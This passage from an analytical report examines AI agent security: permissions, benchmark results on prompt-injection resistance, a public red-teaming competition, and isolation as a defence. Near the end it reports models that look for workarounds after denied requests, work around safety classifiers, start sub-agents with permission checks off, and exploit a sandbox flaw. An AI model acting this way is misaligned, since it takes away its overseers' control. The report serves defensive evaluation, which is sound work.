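Excessive permissions are also much older than capable agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one security vendor's finding that people and programs with cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. Administrators would probably have given agents too much access however capable the agents were, because the available permissions are coarse and narrowing them takes work.

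The evidence that competition increases agents' access is weaker. Clinton writes that boards press security chiefs to move fast, and that employees who are refused an agent will connect one secretly. Both claims are plausible, but Clinton is an executive whose company benefits when customers approve agents, and the account doesn't measure how much access such pressure adds.

Capability probably matters most as a precondition, since few people would give broad access to an agent that kept failing. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of the company's own staff doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is consistent with people giving agents more freedom as their results improve, though the product and its users were changing at the same time. To isolate the effect of the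 model, a company could give a random half of its users a stronger model in an otherwise identical product and compare the permissions each half grants. It could then use Shi and colleagues' method to see how many of the extra permissions the work needed.

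## How well the newest models resist injected instructions

Giving agents wide permissions would be less risky if they rarely followed injected instructions. The newest models ignore nearly all such instructions in some tests but follow more than half in others. Anyone who wants to run agents without isolation therefore needs to know which tests resemble the attacks they will face.

Developers publish most of these results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared within days of each other in September 2026. Both companies released successors in November, described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

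### Results on a shared set of attacks

Both companies use a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public contests in attacking AI agents. In each test, an agent does an ordinary job, such as writing code, calling tools or operating a computer through its screen, and some of the content it reads contains an attack. The attack succeeds if the agent does something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making a payment the user didn't want. Gray Swan selected about 1,800 attacks from its contests that worked on several models, and estimated the chance that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeds at least once.

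| Model | Attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

Most of the other non-Claude models in Anthropic's comparison scored between 24% and 53%. The two OpenAI rows come from OpenAI's own card, whose set had six more attacks. OpenAI submitted a version of Astra with safeguards on, while Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against prompt injection. The comparison between companies is therefore approximate, though the difference in safeguards should have helped Astra.

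Fable 5.1's score rests on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.16% per attempt. The attacks succeeded mostly when the agent was operating a computer through its screen. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 4.1% of the time in that setting, 0.3% of the time when the agent was coding, and never when it was calling tools.

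A model's score on this benchmark can change even when the model doesn't. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reported rates of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 for that model, compared with 5.5% within 15 for the older Opus 4.8. By September, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Opus 5 scored 0.4% and 4.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol's published rate within 15 attempts also rose, from 20.0% to 27.0%, probably for the same reason. Opus 5's September rate within 15 attempts was more than twice its July rate, so a company that read only the July figure would have overestimated the model's resistance.

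OpenAI's models do better in its own tests than in Gray Swan's. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol, another model in Astra's generation, scored 97.13%, according to Cross (2026), *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. If attempts were independent, Astra's rate would give an attacker about a 3% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts, roughly a third of what Gray Swan measured. One likely reason for the difference is that the attacks in OpenAI's tests come from the attacking model GPT-Red, and OpenAI trains its models against attackers of the same kind.

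### Attackers that improve

Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security", so it also reports results against Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains. Shade gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. Gray Swan trained the original coding attacker on those scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the newer ones. It has since built a stronger coding attacker, trained for longer on more varied attacks.

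Anthropic tests web browsing in 110 scenarios of its own, with attacks that professional testers developed against Opus 4.7. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before acting and had no special protection against injections.

| Model | Coding, original attacker | Coding, stronger attacker | Computer use | Browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 0.07% | 2.64% |
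| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 0.18% | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 2.50% | 6.04% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 2.25% | 0.28% |

Opus 5 resisted the original coding attacker much better than Fable 5 did, but the stronger attacker succeeded slightly more often against Opus 5. Sonnet 5, a mid-sized model, was the most resistant in coding and browsing but among the least resistant in computer use. The rankings of OpenAI's models also vary by test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's indirect tests of the three GPT-5.6 models, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Luna, the most resistant on that test, was the least resistant on another. A buyer who picks a model by its rank on one test may therefore pick the wrong one for the intended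 work.

Anthropic calls the stronger coding attacker a useful stress test but "a highly permissive threat model". Real attackers usually don't know the exact task an agent is doing, and repeated attempts raise the risk that someone notices. These are fair reasons not to treat 57% as a forecast. But an attacker can subscribe to the same product and practise on common tasks, such as reviewing a code change, without alerting any victim. Gray Swan also trained the original attacker against older models, so one trained against Fable 5.1 might have done better.

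Part of Fable 5.1's result comes from the older Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's system hands Opus 4.8 any request that a classifier judges to touch on dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. In the test with the stronger attacker, the system handed over about 64% of requests. All the successful attacks were among these, rather than among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly.

This is strong evidence that the newer model resists injected instructions much better than one would conclude from the 57% figure. However, the classifier chooses which requests to hand over, so Opus 4.8 may have received the most dangerous ones. Either way, users are exposed to the whole system, and the classifier, a safeguard against a different danger, has weakened the system's defence against injected instructions. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

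Extra defences around the model help, though less against an attacker who can keep trying. Anthropic's injection probes check the results of tool calls before the model acts on them and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. Against the stronger coding attacker, the probes cut the share of attempts that succeeded on Fable 5.1 from 57% to 13%. But the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the probes. Auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that checks the model's actions. It stopped every attack on Fable 5.1 in the browsing test, which allowed only ten attempts per scenario.

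### The public competition

People may find attacks that automated tools miss. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a public competition that Gray Swan designed with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and attempted more than 272,000 attacks against 13 models in 41 scenarios. The models acted as agents that answered email, shopped, controlled smart homes, wrote code and operated computers.

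The competition counted an attempt as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. An agent that leaked a file and then mentioned it in its reply did not count. The competition's success rates are therefore lower than the rates at which participants got agents to do harm. Hidden attacks are more worrying, though, because a user who notices the damage can at least try to limit it.

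Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3.2% of attempts, and beat every model at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes continued at a roughly constant rate for the full three weeks, which suggests that each model had more than a small number of weaknesses. However, the models did not change during that time, and developers could later use the attacks to train better ones. Gray Swan gave each company the data on its own models for this purpose, but withheld some of the attacks so that later tests would include ones the models had not trained on.

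One template worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios with little change. Gray Swan also tried each of 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while attacks that had beaten weak models rarely worked on strong ones. An attacker who beats the most resistant model therefore has an attack that will often work on the others too. This weakens the case for protecting an agent by having another company's model check its work, at least if that model reads the same text.

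Dziemian argues that even 0.5% is a serious risk because a deployed agent may read thousands of outside items a day. That somewhat overstates the danger, because the 0.5% is a share of attacks, and nearly all of those items will be harmless. How many attacks an agent faces depends on who can write to it and what they could gain. A public customer service address will receive more than an internal calendar. Gray Swan also sells testing and monitoring for AI agents, so it benefits when companies worry about these attacks, although the competition's data support its main findings.

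### Capability and training

In the competition, a model's capability correlated at best weakly with its resistance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, among the most capable models at the time, was the easiest to hijack. The company that built a model was a much better predictor of its resistance than its benchmark scores were, and models with nearly equal scores differed widely in resistance. This fits the earlier evidence that resistance depends mainly on how developers train a model.

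Within one company's range, however, the more capable models did better. The attack success rate fell from 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro also resisted the transferred attacks much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a company trains all its models against injections in the same way, a more capable one may learn more from that training, as Howe and colleagues found with much smaller models. But companies don't publish enough about their training to show that they trained these models the same way.

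The next generation of Claude models broke the pattern, because Sonnet 5 resisted injections better than the larger Opus 5 and Fable 5 in coding and browsing. Newer models don't always resist better than older ones either. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, blocked injections less well than its predecessors, even with its safeguards. The researchers criticize Anthropic for disclosing this quietly under a reassuring headline. Fable 5.1 then regained the lost resistance on Gray Swan's benchmark. Capability rose both times, so neither change followed from it.

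OpenAI's progress is harder to interpret because Astra is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI also expanded its training against GPT-Red. Either change, or both, could explain the fall from 27.0% to 8.5%. OpenAI credits the training.

A cleaner way to separate the two is to keep the same trained model and vary how much it can think. Anthropic did this with two of its models by switching their step-by-step reasoning on and off:

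| Attempts that succeeded | Sonnet 5, reasoning on | Sonnet 5, reasoning off | Opus 5, reasoning on | Opus 5, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original attacker | 0.30% | 0.15% | 2.68% | 3.61% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 19.47% | 40.30% | 90.93% | 84.94% |
| Computer use | 2.25% | 4.86% | 0.18% | 3.57% |

Reasoning helped both models at computer use and roughly halved the stronger attacker's success against Sonnet 5. It made Opus 5 slightly worse against the same attacker, though Opus 4.8 probably answered some of those requests too. More reasoning seems to help a model that already tends to distrust injected text, but it doesn't reliably make a model distrustful. Buyers who expect better models to make isolation unnecessary therefore can't infer resistance from a model's general ability. They have to test each new version, preferably on their own tasks.

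### What repetition does to a small rate

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At Opus 5's July rate of 0.2%, this gives an attacker a 3.0% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts and an 86% chance in 1,000. By this estimate, even a rate this low gives almost no protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

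But the measured rate for 15 attempts was 2.0%, a third lower than the formula predicts. Other models have larger gaps. GPT-5.6 Sol's July rate of 3.1% on one attempt would give 38% within 15 if attempts were independent, but the measured rate was 20.0%. VentureBeat reports an even larger gap from February. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen, succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. If attempts were independent, eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%.

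The main reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. A failed attack is evidence that the agent is in one of the harder situations, where the next attempt will probably fail too. In the original coding test, 0.3% of attempts on Sonnet 5 succeeded. If the successes had been spread evenly across the 40 scenarios, 200 attempts on each would have succeeded at least once in about 18 of them, but they did so in only seven.

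A simple example illustrates how much this matters. In the middle column below, every situation is equally vulnerable. In the right-hand column, only one situation in 30 is vulnerable, and each attempt there succeeds 6% of the time. In both columns, the average success rate for a single attempt is 0.2%.

| Attempts | All situations equally vulnerable | One situation in 30 vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
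| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 18% | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 3.3% |

The right-hand column matches Opus 5's measured 2.0%, but so would many other mixtures that give different results for 1,000 attempts. A company therefore can't predict from results for 15 attempts what a persistent attacker would achieve. If attackers kept drawing on the same stock of attacks, the risk would probably fall between the two columns.

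People don't do that. They learn from failures, share what works and move on to other situations. This helps explain why participants in the competition kept succeeding at a steady rate, while repeated attempts on a single benchmark scenario seem to bring diminishing returns. With the same number of attempts per scenario, Shade's stronger version also raised the number of scenarios with at least one success against Sonnet 5 from seven to 36, a far larger gain than more attempts with the weaker version would have brought.

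Attempts on different users are not independent either, because agents that share a model tend to fail together. If an attacker sends the same email to 1,000 of them, about two attempts should succeed at a rate of 0.2%, but the real number could be zero or hundreds. An insurer or a company with thousands of agents would much prefer a few failures every month to hundreds in a single month, even if the average loss were the same.

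Whether isolation is worth its cost can depend on how many attempts an attacker gets. In the earlier break-even example, with $200,000 at stake, isolation was worth its cost once more than 0.25% of attacks succeeded. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 is below that threshold with one attempt and above it with 15.

### Open-ended work and weaker resistance

*AutoDojo* found in June 2026 that attacks also succeed more often when users leave more of the task to the agent, probably because a vague request gives the model little to check an injected instruction against. ASPI, a study by the AI company Scale, found a related weakness in agents that ask for clarification. Vague requests are usually worth clarifying, so this weakness affects the same kind of work.

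Isolation handles open-ended tasks worst, so these are the tasks for which users would most like to rely on the model's own judgement, but they are also where that judgement is easiest to mislead. Average attack success rates hide this if they mix precise requests with vague ones. A company that has isolated its agent for routine payments and is thinking of removing the isolation for open-ended jobs should expect a higher attack success rate than the published average.

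The gap between coding and computer use may have a similar cause. VentureBeat reports that the attack on Opus 4.6 failed all 200 times in a constrained coding environment. An agent that operates a whole computer encounters more kinds of content and has more ways to act on it. But it also has to read text from images, and developers have had less practice defending it, so open-endedness is only one possible explanation. Tests with the stronger Shade attacker have since shown that coding agents aren't inherently safe.

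Products are moving toward the vaguer end regardless. In late September OpenAI introduced dots, always-on agents running on GPT-6 Astra, which it describes as "built to handle everything". An always-on agent also gives attackers more time and more messages in which to try injecting instructions.

### Harm that resistance doesn't prevent

A model that ignored every injected instruction could still follow a harmful request from a user who had been deceived, as the employee was in Anthropic's phishing exercise. A perfect score on tests of indirect injection would have made no difference, because the instruction to steal credentials came from the employee. OpenAI's 99.99% resistance to direct attacks wouldn't have helped either, because those tests measure whether a user can make the model break the developer's rules, and the employee's prompt may not have broken any.

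The model's remaining defence is to recognise that the request is harmful whoever makes it. Anthropic measures this with requests that violate its usage policy. Without added safeguards, Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1) refused 90.3% of malicious requests in Claude Code and 85.7% of malicious computer-use tasks. Most of these involved obviously harmful things, such as malware, covert surveillance and mass abuse of online services. But a request to gather some credentials and send them to a server can be part of a system administrator's ordinary work, so the model has to judge whether the user wants it done, often with only the user's word to go on. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

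Agents also do harm by mistake, with no attacker involved. OpenAI tested Astra in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing, project management and sales software. The instructions were often ambiguous, similar files and contacts were easy to confuse, and every task had a safe way to finish. These are the shares of tests in which the agent caused harm:

| Kind of harm | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol, told when to ask | GPT-6 Astra, told when to ask |
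|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harm | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the last two columns, the models have a policy on when to stop for the user's approval, which is how OpenAI deploys them by default. The improvement from one model to the next is large, and unlike resistance to a particular attacker, it should carry over to ordinary use. But even with the policy, Astra still made an unauthorised transaction in about one in 23 relevant tasks, and the policy did nothing to reduce its data leaks. OpenAI designed both these tasks and its injection tests, in which Astra followed the injected instructions about 0.2% of the time, to provoke failures, so both rates should be much lower in daily work. For a user whose agent mostly reads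 trusted material, mistakes could well be a larger danger than injection.

Isolation protects against only some of these failures. A fixed plan doesn't help if the planner has confused two customers with the same name, because the plan itself contains the mistake. Capability tracking could stop a confidential file from reaching someone who isn't one of its permitted readers, whether an attacker or a planning error determined the recipient. A spending cap would likewise limit the damage from a wrong payment, whatever its cause.

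Agents sometimes try to bypass the boundary on their own initiative. OpenAI placed its models in work situations where the right response to a warning or denied request was to stop. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a workaround in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, mostly when little was at stake. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Fable 5.1 and found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. In very rare cases, it started sub-agents with permission checks turned off. These made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and in all of them the model was trying to finish the user's task.

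An outside partner of Anthropic's also found the model using a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity, and the partner later found that the older Fable 5 had used the same flaw. None of these cases involved injected instructions. They make isolation more necessary as models improve, because a capable agent that persists in trying to finish a job can do more with excess access. They also make isolation harder to provide, because a boundary that contained a less capable agent may not contain a more capable one.

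### Whether experts would rely on resistance

Independent security experts have mostly answered no. Bruce Schneier, a prominent writer on computer security, argued in August 2025 that no AI agent was secure against prompt injection and that people should think hard before deploying one. In December 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers may never fully eliminate the problem, and advised them to design systems that limit what a hijacked model can do. Both statements predate the models in the tables above, and attack success rates have fallen a long way since. But lower rates don't resolve their objection, which was that nobody can guarantee how a model will treat hostile text. For the same reason, Willison advises against using agents where an injection could do irreversible damage.

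OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, ties the possible damage to the systems, data and permissions an agent has, according to TechRepublic. TechRepublic itself advises having ordinary code check every tool call against what the user is authorised to do, and having a person approve payments, data exports and destructive actions. It also reports that OpenAI used GPT-Red to attack Vendy, an agent that runs a vending machine in one of the company's offices. Although the attacker easily persuaded Vendy to cut its prices, put goods worth over $100 on sale for half a dollar and cancel someone else's order, Vendy could lose only what was in the machine.

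Anthropic has gone furthest in relying on learned defences. Its auto mode checks both what the model reads and what it does, and the company writes that an attack "would have to defeat both independently to succeed". The browsing results support this. But both checks use classifiers trained on examples, so an attack that one misses may also get past the other. The checks make a hijacking less likely but don't make any action impossible for the agent, which is why Anthropic also runs many of its agents in sandboxes and virtual machines.

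OpenAI similarly regards alignment, meaning training a model to pursue the right goals, as the main way to prevent misbehaviour, with monitoring as a further layer. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, described a layered defence that also includes safeguards that block misbehaviour and, during research, sandboxes to contain the models.

Astra was OpenAI's most injection-resistant model when it came out, but OpenAI isolated it more strictly than earlier models during development, for reasons that had little to do with injections. OpenAI had tightened its controls after difficult hacking tests led to an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. It then judged that Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws without human guidance, so it paused internal work with the model wherever the new safeguards were not yet in place.
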